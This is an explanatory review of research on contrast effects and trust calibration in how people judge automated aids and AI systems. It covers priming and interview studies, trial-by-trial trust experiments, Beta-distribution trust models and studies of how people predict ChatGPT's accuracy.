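# Contrast effects in how people judge automated systems against themselves, other people and other systems

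## What a contrast effect is and how trust in automation is measured

An automated aid can be anything from a simple alarm to a language model that recommends an answer. People judge how good an aid is partly by its own record and partly by comparing it with their own performance, a colleague's, another system's, or what they had expected. A contrast effect is a shift in a judgement away from such a comparison standard, so the same aid seems better when compared with something worse, and vice versa. The idea is old in psychology, but automation researchers took it up late. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, ran what was to their knowledge the first experiment on how contrast changes a person's trust in an aid from moment to moment.

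In their paper's hypothetical case, Amy and Marina are medically identical, and each finds a painful lesion on her skin. A doctor and a clinical decision system both assess them. The doctor diagnoses skin cancer only in Amy, the system diagnoses it in both women, and an expert review confirms that the system was right. Both women's trust in the system should therefore go up, and the question is whether it should go up equally.

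It seems it should, since the system did the same thing both times. Marina also seems to have more reason to be impressed, because without the system she would have gone home with an untreated cancer. Both intuitions are correct, but they answer different questions.

### Contrast and assimilation

The opposite of contrast is assimilation, in which a comparison standard pulls the judgement towards itself. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, stress that the two words describe only the direction of a shift and imply nothing about the mental process behind it. (Yang and colleagues define contrast more loosely, as any unintended effect of earlier or simultaneous stimuli on a judgement. Taken literally, that would cover assimilation too, so the directional definition is the better one to keep.)

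Herr, Sherman and Fazio showed both effects in 1983. *Consequences of Priming* (Herr, 1986) describes how they exposed people to examples of real animals of various sizes and then, in what looked like an unrelated experiment, asked them to judge the size of imaginary animals. People given extremely small examples judged the imaginary animals to be larger than people given extremely large examples did. In a second study, imaginary animals likewise seemed less ferocious after extremely ferocious real ones. Moderate examples instead drew judgements towards them.

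Herr's own 1986 experiment did the same with people, and it gives usable numbers. He had 160 students search a letter puzzle for four famous names, then read an ambiguous description of a man called Donald and rate his hostility on an 11-point scale. Students who had found Dracula, Hitler and similar names rated Donald at 5.17, while those who had found Santa Claus and Shirley Temple rated him at 6.71. That is contrast. With milder names the order flipped: 6.82 after moderately hostile figures such as the boxer Joe Frazier, and 5.69 after moderately nonhostile ones such as Robin Hood. (Henry Kissinger was also in the nonhostile group.)

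A simple formula helps to keep the two directions apart. It is an illustration, and none of these researchers proposed it:

judgement = quality − k × (standard − neutral point)

Quality is what the judgement would be without a comparison, and the neutral point is the level of the standard at which the comparison does not change the judgement. A positive k gives contrast, a negative k gives assimilation, and a k of zero means that the comparison has no effect. For example, suppose an aid has a quality of 80 on a 100-point scale, the neutral point is 70 and k is 0.2. Beside a doctor with a quality of 90, the aid is judged at 80 − 0.2 × (90 − 70) = 76. Beside a doctor with a quality of 50, it is judged at 80 − 0.2 × (50 − 70) = 84. If k is −0.2 instead, the aid is judged at 84 beside the better doctor and 76 beside the worse one.

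If two groups judge the same thing against different standards, subtracting one group's judgment from the other's cancels the neutral point, so an experimenter can estimate k without knowing where that point is. Herr had other students rate the famous names on the same scale, and the two extreme sets of names averaged 1.04 and 8.77. Donald's rating fell by 1.54 points across that gap of 7.73, which makes k about 0.2. The same calculation gives about −0.6 for the moderate names, so k is not constant in Herr's data but changes sign as the standard gets more extreme.

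A difference between two groups doesn't show which group's judgments shifted. Herr didn't include a group without famous names, and the nearest thing to a baseline is a pretest in which 48 other students gave Donald an average rating of 5.27. Three of his four groups rated Donald higher than that, including the one that had just looked for Robin Hood's name. The same problem affects any trust experiment that compares users given a strong standard with users given a weak one but has no group without a standard.

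Herr attributes the opposite effects of moderate and extreme examples to how many features they share with the target. An ambiguous target shares enough features with a moderate example for people to put the two in one category and judge the target as a typical member. It shares too few with an extreme example, which therefore serves only as a standard of comparison. Bless and Schwarz give a more general account, in which the direction of the effect depends on how people use whatever comes to mind. Information they include in their picture of the thing they are judging produces assimilation, and information they include in their picture of the standard produces contrast. For example, thinking of a scandal-ridden politician such as Richard Nixon makes politicians in general seem less trustworthy, because Nixon is one of them, but makes Newt Gingrich seem more trustworthy, because people compare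 him with Nixon.

By that logic, one chatbot's mistake should make chatbots in general look worse and a named rival look better. But Bless and Schwarz add that people who know little about an individual judge it by what they think of its category, so one system's failure could also lower trust in other systems, an effect called spillover.

Herr's method, in which an apparently unrelated task brings an idea to mind before the judgement, belongs to a family of techniques that drew heavy criticism after 2011. Sherman (2021) describes how social priming became a "lightning rod of controversy" in the same year that large-scale fraud by one of its practitioners, Diederik Stapel, was exposed. Barker, in a dissertation on social comparison and judgements of faces, argues that sorting standards into "moderate" and "extreme" can also be problematic. This evidence is therefore weak support for any exact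 point at which assimilation gives way to contrast.

Contrast itself has better support, much of it from job interviews. In a 1972 experiment, Wexley, Yukl, Kovacs and Sanders showed people two videotaped interviews and then asked them to rate the candidate in a third. Mills (2004), in *The Contrast Effect in a Competency Based Situational Interview*, reports that the first two candidates accounted for 80% of the variance in ratings of an average third candidate, but only 1% or 2% if the third was clearly good or clearly bad. Yang and colleagues, citing the same experiment, give "up to 12%". The two summaries do not match, and 80% is very high for an effect in psychology. The pattern Mills describes is still plausible, because ratings of an average candidate are the easiest to shift.

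Later studies found smaller effects. In *Contrast effect in the interview*, Schuh (1978) had 120 professional interviewers and 180 managers judge videotaped applicants. Contrast explained 3.7% of the variance in judgements of the final applicant and an average of 6.5% for the three before, while the applicants' actual level explained 8.7%. Mills examined 237 pairs of consecutive interviews for cabin crew jobs at a British airline. The previous candidate's score correlated at −0.145 with whether the next candidate got the job, which is detectable but much weaker than the 0.724 correlation for the candidate's own score.

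*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) uses the largest dataset, with about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and about 8,000 at a consulting company. The assignment of candidates to interviewers and time slots was nearly random, and other interviewers' ratings provided an independent measure of how good each candidate was. A candidate interviewed right after someone who got a "yes" was about 15% less likely to get a "yes" in the grant interviews and about 40% less likely at the company. Other mechanisms could produce some of this effect, such as the gambler's fallacy (an interviewer might feel that two good candidates in a row are unlikely), though simple versions of them do not fit the data.

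Contrast was also stronger between consecutive candidates who were similar, for instance in gender or field of study. This seems to conflict with Herr's idea that overlap brings assimilation. A likely explanation is that interviewers never mistake one candidate for part of another, so similarity only makes the earlier candidate more likely to come to mind as a standard of comparison. People also tend to show contrast when they compare themselves with others, and *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) found that it was by far the dominant response.

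### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Researchers looking for contrast in judgements of an aid usually measure trust. Most of the field's vocabulary follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following an aid's advice or handing it the task.

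Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. In overtrust, trust exceeds the aid's capability, and the likely result is misuse, where people rely on the aid when they shouldn't. Lee and See's examples include the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In distrust, trust falls short of the aid's capability, and the likely result is disuse, where people reject an aid that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. A contrast effect threatens calibration. In the worked example, the aid deserved 80 throughout but got 76 or 84, depending on what it was compared with.

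Researchers usually measure trust in automation by asking people to rate it. Many studies use a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, which gives one measurement per person. Yang and colleagues instead had participants move a slider after every trial, from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and converted its position to a number from 0 to 100. Subtracting the previous trial's rating from the current one gives the trust adjustment, so 40 trials yield 39 adjustments per person. A rise from 62 to 67, for example, is an adjustment of +5. Rating trust after every trial is much better suited to finding contrast effects because the experimenter can match each adjustment to what the aid and the person had just done.

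A rating of 80 on the slider does not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 80% of the time, and nobody knows what expected accuracy it corresponds to. Researchers can use ratings to tell whether trust went up, or went up more in one condition than in another, but they need other evidence to tell whether trust is too high.

Counting how often people agree with an aid overstates their reliance on it, since they would often have given the same answer anyway. Yang and colleagues recorded each participant's choice before and after the recommendation. A participant relies on the aid when it disagrees with their first choice and they switch to its answer. Trials where the aid agrees with the first choice provide little evidence about reliance.

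People often rely more on automation when they trust it more, but not always. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, so other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A heavy workload can also push people to use an aid that they do not much trust.

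Ratings of an aid can wrongly predict who will use it because they leave out self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the aid. An expert may sincerely rate an aid at 80 but never use it because she would rate herself at 95, while a beginner who rates the same aid at 60 may follow it every time.

### Two questions about an aid

The expert and the beginner show why two questions need to stay separate.

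An aid's accuracy does not depend on who is judging it. If an aid gets 80 cases in 100 right, a user who would get 60 right alone and a user who would get 90 right alone should both say 80. If the weaker user says 84 and the stronger one says 76, contrast with their own skill has made both estimates wrong.

Whether someone should use an aid for a task depends on how it compares with the alternative, such as doing the task themselves. Suppose two users of the same aid must each either hand over the whole task or keep it, and cannot tell in advance which cases the aid will get wrong. The weaker user gains 20 correct answers per hundred by handing over the task, while the stronger user loses 10. The weaker user should therefore use the aid and the stronger user should not, and these opposite choices do not mean that either has misjudged it.

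A contrast effect is therefore an error only when people are judging how accurate a system is. Deciding whether to use the system requires a comparison, which people can get wrong, for instance by overrating themselves, but the mistake is then in their belief about their own ability.

Job interviews have the same structure. Silverman and Wexley (1987), in *The Selection Interview*, describe contrast as rating applicants against one another "rather than against an established standard of excellence". An interviewer with five applicants for one vacancy has to compare them with one another. Radbruch and Schiprowski's interviewers, however, had no explicit quota and could have said yes to everyone who was good enough, so the previous candidate should not have affected their decision about the next.

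The system's diagnoses of Amy and Marina are equally strong evidence of its accuracy. In real life, a doctor's miss might suggest that the case was hard, which would make the system's success more impressive, but Amy and Marina are medically identical by stipulation. Marina's case is stronger evidence for consulting the system in addition to this doctor, because the system caught something the doctor missed.

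A trust slider does not specify whether participants should rate how accurate an aid is or how useful it is to them. Lee and See's definition arguably leans towards usefulness, since an aid that only repeats what its user already knew has done little to help with the user's goals. A participant whose trust rating jumps after the aid saves her from a mistake may be overestimating its accuracy, or she may be reasonably reporting that it has just proved useful to her. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would also have to ask a question with a checkable answer, such as how many of the next hundred cases the aid will get right.

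## How trust changes after each trial, depending on whether the user was right

Experimenters need to know what a user would have answered alone to find out whether an aid gains more trust by correcting the user's mistakes than by agreeing with them. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, studied trust this way and found that valid recommendations raised trust less among users who were more capable of doing the task themselves. Invalid recommendations lowered trust by more than valid ones raised it, but the drop was smaller if the user's final performance didn't suffer.

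That study was a forerunner of the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues. The earlier study's subtitle already mentions the contrast effect, so the later paper's claim to be the first on the subject is slightly overstated. The 2021 experiment deserves a closer look because it gives a separate figure for nearly every combination of right and wrong answers.

### A memory test with an imperfect aid

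Seventy-five adults, with an average age of 23, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, a filler task meant to reduce their memory for the pictures to a moderate level. In each of 40 trials, participants saw an old picture next to a new one, chose the one they remembered and rated their confidence. A line of text then showed which picture an image recognition algorithm suggested. Participants gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and moved the trust slider. Because there were only two pictures, the feedback also showed whether the algorithm had been right.

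The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the participant's group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect. Its reliability did not significantly affect how much participants adjusted their trust, so Yang and colleagues pooled the groups.

The participant's first answer, the recommendation and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Their names in the table are informal.

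| Pattern | First answer | Aid | Final answer | Participants | Mean trust adjustment (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 (1.0) |
| Rescued | Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 (1.3) |
| Good advice refused | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 (1.7) |
| Bad advice refused | Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 (4.4) |
| Both wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 (4.2) |
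| Misled | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 (4.6) |
| Abandoned a right answer | Right | Right | Wrong | 5 | Too rare to analyse |
| Abandoned a wrong answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Too rare to analyse |

The two rare patterns occurred only when a participant dropped an answer that the aid had just agreed with, which almost nobody did.

### Which comparisons show contrast

If people judge an aid against themselves, its success should look better when they have just failed. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid rescued participants from their own mistake, and by 1.2 points when they and the aid were both right (p < .001). These cases are comparable because the aid and the final answer were correct in each. The average within-person difference was about half the standard deviation of those differences (Cohen's d = 0.53).

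If contrast affects trust, an aid's failure should also look worse to someone who had the right answer. Yang and colleagues found that trust fell by 5.0 points when participants were misled and by 4.2 when they were wrong along with the aid, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = .07, d = 0.24). Each person saw only 4 to 12 failures, so individual averages were noisy. With the 58 participants in this comparison, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.37 or more, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the size observed.

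A bigger problem is that the misled participants had also given up a right answer because of the aid. Participants who were right and refused the bad advice lost only 3.7 points of trust, less than those who were wrong along with the aid. Whether a failure lowers trust more when people were right at first therefore depends on how often they give in. If they keep a right answer about 62% of the time, the average drop is 4.2 points whether they were right or wrong at first. If they keep it more often, trust falls less among those who were right.

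This problem does not affect the trials in which the system was right. When participants had been wrong on those trials, their trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the good advice and by 1.6 if they refused it. Both increases are larger than 1.2 points, but Yang and colleagues did not test the difference between 1.6 and 1.2.

*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* casts more doubt on contrast effects after an aid fails. In its mental rotation experiment, 35 students did 60 trials of matching a reference image to one of five options, again with an imperfect aid. Trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong answer and second most when it contradicted a right one, whereas a contrast effect would produce the opposite order. Perhaps false reassurance is especially damaging to trust. Experimenters can separate it from ordinary failure when there are five options, because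 the aid and its user can give different wrong answers. In a two-choice task, they always give the same answer when both are wrong, so the aid always confirms the user's mistake.

### Outcome bias and the larger effect of failures

Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it happened to turn out badly. In another hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, a clinical system wrongly tells two medically identical men, Mark and Brian, that they are at very low risk of colon cancer. Mark, a hypochondriac with full insurance, gets a colonoscopy anyway, and doctors remove the cancerous polyps. Brian can't afford one and develops cancer. Brian has more reason to be angry, but both men have the same evidence about the system's accuracy.

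The equivalent comparison in the memory test is between participants who took bad advice, whose trust fell by 5.0 points, and those who refused it, whose trust fell by 3.7 (p = .01, d = 0.36). After good advice, the gains of 1.9 and 1.6 points did not differ significantly (p = .29). Yang and colleagues suggest that a self-serving bias explains the lack of a difference, since people like to take credit for good results and may have given the aid less credit than it deserved for saving them from an error.

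Differences in prior trust could explain both results. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, and people follow aids more when they already trust them. In a similar task, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) grouped trials by the user's latest trust rating and found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and how often users switched to the AI's answer. Someone whose trust is at 85 can lose more trust, and gain less, than someone at 50. That would exaggerate the drop among misled participants and shrink the gain among rescued ones, which could create an apparent outcome bias after failures and hide a real one after successes.

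If rescued participants already trusted the aid more than average, their gain of 1.9 understates the effect of a rescue, so contrast after successes is probably a little stronger than it looks. After failures, the same bias overstates contrast, so the marginal effect there may be even weaker.

Failures also had a much larger effect than successes. Among participants who gave a wrong answer and kept it, trust fell by 4.2 points when the aid was wrong and rose by 1.6 when it was right (d = 0.66). Among those who gave a right answer and kept it, trust fell by 3.7 points and rose by 1.2 (d = 0.62). Earlier experiments had found the same asymmetry with only one or two failures in a long run of successes, and in this experiment it held with 12 failures in 40 trials. Pharmacists working with pill-recognition software react similarly. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* found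 an average change in trust of 2.98 after a correct prediction and 15.80 after an incorrect one, and *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* also found larger changes after errors.

The difference in size does not by itself show a bias, although researchers call it negativity bias. If someone keeps a running average of the aid's record and it stands at 75%, one more success moves it a small fraction of the 25 points up to 100. One more failure moves it the same fraction of the 75 points down to 0, which is three times as far. In the memory test, the ratios were 2.6 and 3.1, and average trust at the end was between 57 and 82, depending on the aid's reliability. Averaging could therefore account for most of the difference.

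### Forty trials with the same aid

A difference of 0.7 points per trial could add up. Suppose two people use the same aid for 40 trials. The aid is right 80% of the time. Working alone, one person is right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

Adding up the average adjustments requires assuming that the aid's errors are independent of the users' errors, and that each pattern moves trust by the same amount every time and for both users. It also requires assuming that both users keep any answer the aid agrees with and switch in half of disagreements, whether their first answer was right or wrong. That rate is realistic, since users switched in 49% of disagreements in one of Srinivasan and Thomason's conditions.

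| Pattern | Adjustment per trial | Trials, stronger user | Trials, weaker user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | +1.2 | 28.8 | 19.2 |
| Rescued | +1.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Good advice refused | +1.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Bad advice refused | −3.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Misled | −5.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Both wrong | −4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Total change in trust** | | **+5.5** | **+11.1** |

If both users start with the same level of trust in the aid, the weaker user ends up trusting it 5.6 points more. The aid's successes account for 5.3 of those points. The gap varies with how often the users switch, but it stays between 2.6 and 8.6 points as long as both switch at the same rates. It would be smaller if the aid tended to fail on the same items as people do, because the aid would then correct fewer of the weaker user's mistakes.

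One error by the aid in place of a success also lowers trust by about 5.6 points, so it has about the same effect as a 30-point difference in the users' own accuracy.

That estimate is probably still too high, because the same arithmetic exaggerates the effect of reliability. Over 40 trials, an aid that is right 90% of the time fails eight fewer times than one that is right 70% of the time, so trust in it should end up about 45 points higher. Yang and colleagues found a gap of only 25 points, with average ratings after the last trial of 81.6 for the 90% aid and 56.6 for the 70% aid. The gap is probably smaller because people adjust their trust less as they get used to an aid, and because the slider stops at 100. If the gap between the two users shrinks in proportion, it would be about 3 points. In the formula from the previous section, a gap of 3 to 6 points between users whose accuracy differs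 by 30 percentage points gives a k of 0.1 to 0.2.

The order and choice of cases could also affect how trust changes. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust declined over one series of cases but stayed comparatively stable over another.

### Weak points in the evidence

The difference is under one point on a 100-point scale. The effect size is still moderate (Cohen's d = 0.53) because participants' average gains varied so little.

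The experimenters controlled how often the aid was right, but they could only observe whether participants were right. People fail more often on hard items, so when the aid is right and the participant is wrong, the item is usually hard. Participants may be impressed by the aid's success on a hard item, whether or not they got it wrong themselves. A study could address this by showing some pictures, chosen at random, for longer. Participants would then remember those pictures better for a reason unrelated to the pictures themselves.

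A rescue also differs from an ordinary success because the aid disagreed with the participant. In a two-choice task, the two must have chosen different options if only the aid was right, and the same option if both were. Disagreement attracts attention, so participants may move the slider further after a rescue simply because they noticed what the aid did, even if they never compared it with themselves.

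The missing patterns make it harder to separate these explanations. A full analysis would vary the first and final answers independently, which is impossible here because hardly anyone dropped an answer that the aid had endorsed. Yang and colleagues describe the first answer as the only difference between a rescue and a case where both were right, but the rescued participant also changed their mind.

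The experiment compared trials within the same person and found that people's trust rises more after they have been wrong. The 40-trial illustration also requires that people who are wrong more often end up trusting the aid more. Yang and colleagues modeled trust after the last trial and found that it rose by 1.32 points for each percentage point of reliability and was higher among people with a greater general tendency to trust automation. Their model did not include the participant's own accuracy, so it did not test the prediction about weaker users.

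### The Beta-distribution model of trust

If adjustments shrink with experience, a model of trust needs some kind of memory. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, supply one by giving each user two running scores: α for good experiences with the aid and β for bad ones. On each trial, trust follows a Beta distribution, which is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and the predicted rating is the mean of that distribution:

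trust = α / (α + β)

after a success: α increases by s

after a failure: β increases by f

The starting values of α and β reflect what the user thought of the aid beforehand, and s and f measure how strongly that user reacts to a success or a failure. For most participants, f was larger than s. This is better evidence of negativity bias than the raw adjustments, because the model already accounts for trust having more room to fall than to rise.

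For example, suppose s is 20, f is 50, and a user starts with α at 150 and β at 50, so that trust is 0.75, or 75 on the slider. A success raises trust to 170/220, or 77.3, and a failure lowers it to 150/250, or 60. Once the user has more experience and α and β have reached 1,500 and 500, trust is still 75, but a success adds only about 0.25 points and a failure subtracts 1.8. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, had found that trust stabilises in this way over repeated interactions. The pharmacists' adjustments in the study of AI timing also got smaller with repetition, after both correct and incorrect predictions.

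Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from the 2017 experiment, who had each spent 100 trials steering four simulated drones while a detector looked for threats in the drones' images. They predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. The average error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For a fair comparison, they limited all three models to the detector's record, removing inputs such as the user's own behaviour from the older two, so the result doesn't show that those inputs are useless. An average error of 7 points could also hide a contrast effect of 3 to 6 points.

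To include the user's performance, let u be 1 when the user's own answer was right and 0 when it was wrong. The update rule could then become:

after a success: α increases by s + g × (1 − u)

after a failure: β increases by f + h × u

In this extension, which Guo and Yang did not propose, g is the extra credit the aid gets for succeeding where the user failed, and h is the extra blame for failing where the user succeeded. If both are zero, the rule is the original one. In the memory experiment, trust rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points when the participant had been wrong and by 1.2 when they had been right, which suggests that g is roughly half of s. The experiment does not show whether h differs from zero.

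In the original model, trust in an aid with reliability r settles at rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), whatever the user's own accuracy. The extended model replaces s with its average over the user's right and wrong answers, so the user's accuracy affects where trust settles. With s at 20, g at 10, f at 50, h at zero and an aid that is right 80% of the time, trust settles at 62.7 for a user who is right on 90% of trials and at 65.8 for one who is right on 60%. The gap is again about 3 points. Unlike the gap in the simple sum, it doesn't keep growing, but more experience with the aid doesn't remove it, because each new success produces the same contrast.

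*TIP* (2023) already adds a comparison to the Beta model. It extends the model to teams, where people also learn about a robot indirectly, by comparing a teammate's trust in the robot with their own earlier trust and updating accordingly. Adding the user's own performance is harder in practice, because someone has to record it. In the drone experiment in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), participants could follow the detector's alert without looking at the images, so those trials have no unaided answer to compare. Some combinations of right and wrong answers are also very rare. In the illustration, the stronger user and the aid are both wrong less than once in 40 trials, so a model would have to estimate that case mostly from other people's data. Outcome bias, if it is real, would require another term for the final answer.

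Not everyone updates their trust this way. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" follow the model well, "oscillators" have trust that swings much more than it predicts, and "disbelievers" keep their trust very low whatever the aid does. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types with a different trust model, which uses a reward-based measure of the robot's performance. Chung and Yang found them again among 130 people whose detector was right only 62% to 70% of the time. A disbeliever who leaves the slider near zero can show hardly any contrast, so an average of 0.7 points may combine people who react noticeably with people who don't react at all.

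### Evidence from newer AI systems

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments are the closest to a follow-up of the memory test. Users answered a question, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, learned the truth and rated their trust out of 10, for 30 questions in a row. The researchers then tried to predict those ratings from the history of right and wrong answers. One predictor, the AI's accuracy so far minus the user's own, directly measures the contrast between the two, but it correlated with trust at only 0.25 in the sessions they had held back for testing. The correlation was 0.35 for the AI's accuracy over the last five questions, and 0.43 for a running score of its successes and failures that gave more weight to recent ones.

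This is evidence against a large contrast effect but not a small one. Subtracting the user's accuracy from the AI's sets k to 1, several times the value implied by the memory experiment. The measure also weights the earliest questions as heavily as the latest, so it may have predicted poorly for reasons unrelated to the user. A fairer test would check whether adding the user's accuracy to the running score improves the prediction.

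Srinivasan and Thomason used a simulated AI for most of this work, but they repeated the sequence with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In that experiment, they tested whether showing explanations when trust was very low or very high would improve decisions, and it did. They did not report whether trust rose more when the model was right and the user was wrong than when both were right.

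Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that participants relied more on an accurate model than an inaccurate one only when they learned the correct answers, a condition that earlier researchers had taken for granted. Participants first answered 30 reasoning questions alone, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback the difference disappeared, and the inaccurate model persuaded participants slightly more often (48% against 38%).

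A user who never learns the right answer can see that the aid disagreed with them but can't tell whether it corrected a mistake. The kind of contrast seen in the memory test should therefore be weaker, or at least less tied to real performance, in the many everyday chatbot conversations where nobody checks the answer.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the model started high and fell when it made errors, rather than building up as it proved helpful. This fits the asymmetry between failures and successes, and the high starting point leaves less room for a rescue to raise trust. Their preregistered hypotheses concerned the model's record and whether it was arguing for the truth, not whether the participant had been right beforehand. However, they collected unaided answers and released their data, so other researchers could look for a contrast effect.

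*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a design that could separate perceived accuracy from perceived usefulness, which a trust slider combines. After every trial, participants estimate how accurate the AI will be on the next one and separately rate their self-confidence and their trust. If trust were higher after trials where only the AI was right than after trials where both were right, but the accuracy estimates were the same, the extra trust would reflect perceived usefulness. However, participants can delegate a question to the AI without answering it themselves, and on those trials it is unknown whether they would have been wrong.

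## Errors on easy tasks and successes on hard ones

Trust in an automated aid depends on which tasks it fails at as well as how many. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which participants looked for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy trials or difficult ones. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

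Those participants also did worse overall. After seeing errors on easy trials, they lowered their decision criterion, the amount of evidence someone wants before reporting a target. A lower criterion catches more targets but also produces more false alarms. They were relying less on the aid on the trials where people most need help.

An aid that makes errors on easy trials isn't necessarily bad at difficult ones. A detector could miss large objects in plain view and still be excellent at spotting small ones in clutter. The participants' reaction makes sense only if failing at easy things is a sign of failing at harder ones, as it usually is in people.

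### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned that assumption into a formal model. An agent, human or machine, has a single level of ability, and each task has a single level of difficulty. The agent's chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also needs two ratios to rise as tasks get harder:

strong agent's success rate / weak agent's success rate

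strong agent's failure rate / weak agent's failure rate

Because the first ratio rises, success on a hard task is better evidence of strength than success on an easy one. Because the second rises, failure on an easy task is better evidence of weakness than failure on a hard one. The standard models for scoring school tests meet both conditions. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the condition on failure rates the other way round. It must be a slip, since it would make hard failures the more damaging ones and contradict their own predictions.)

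For example, suppose that a strong agent passes easy tasks 95% of the time and hard ones 60% of the time, while a weak agent passes 70% and 20%. An observer who thinks the agent equally likely to be strong or weak then sees it fail an easy task. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is strong is now

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.14

The same calculation for the other results gives the second column of the table. The last two columns are averages of the strong and weak agents' success rates, weighted by the belief in the second column.

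| Result seen | Belief that the agent is strong | Expected success on another easy task | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 83% | 40% |
| Easy failure | 14% | 74% | 26% |
| Hard failure | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Easy success | 58% | 84% | 43% |
| Hard success | 75% | 89% | 50% |

An observer who reasons this way behaves like the participants in the 2006 study. One failure on an easy task lowers the observer's estimate of the agent's success rate on hard tasks from 40% to 26%, while one failure on a hard task lowers it only to 33%.

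The example also shows that failures move trust more than successes do only when the observer expects success more often than not. On easy tasks, a failure lowers the belief by 36 points and a success raises it by only 8, but on hard tasks a failure lowers it by 17 points and a success raises it by 25. The memory test couldn't have shown this, because its aids were right on 70% to 90% of trials.

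All of this assumes that the observer knows how hard each task is for the agent. When the agent is a person, human difficulty will do, meaning how hard a task is for people, measured by the share who fail it. Dreyfuss and Raux's hypothesis is that people apply the same scale to machines, a habit they call human projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

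λ measures how much a person projects human difficulty onto the AI, from 0 for someone who knows what is hard for the AI to 1 for someone who assumes it is whatever is hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by modeling an observer who first guesses that a task is as hard for the AI as it is for people, then gets imprecise information about its real difficulty for the AI. The less precise the information, the closer λ should be to 1, so heavy projection can be a reasonable response to knowing little about the AI.

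### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans differed from their difficulty for a machine. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, to online participants and, in August 2023, to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and failed about a fifth at every level of human difficulty. No current model performs like that, but the experiment was designed to study the people predicting its performance.

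In one study, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had got each one right, with a small bonus for accuracy. ChatGPT's accuracy was much the same at every level of difficulty, but the average prediction for it fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Participants therefore overrated ChatGPT on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

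Each extra percentage point of human difficulty lowered predictions by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.66 points for a person. The flatter slope for ChatGPT could reflect participants' higher expectations of it (80% against 64% for a person, on average), because the ability model allows a flatter slope for an agent that people think is very able. When Dreyfuss and Raux kept only the most optimistic tenth of those who had predicted a person's results, the slope was 0.35. That group is small, but its slope is close to the one for ChatGPT, which suggests that participants thought ChatGPT was good at maths and projected human difficulty onto it almost fully, rather than at about half strength.

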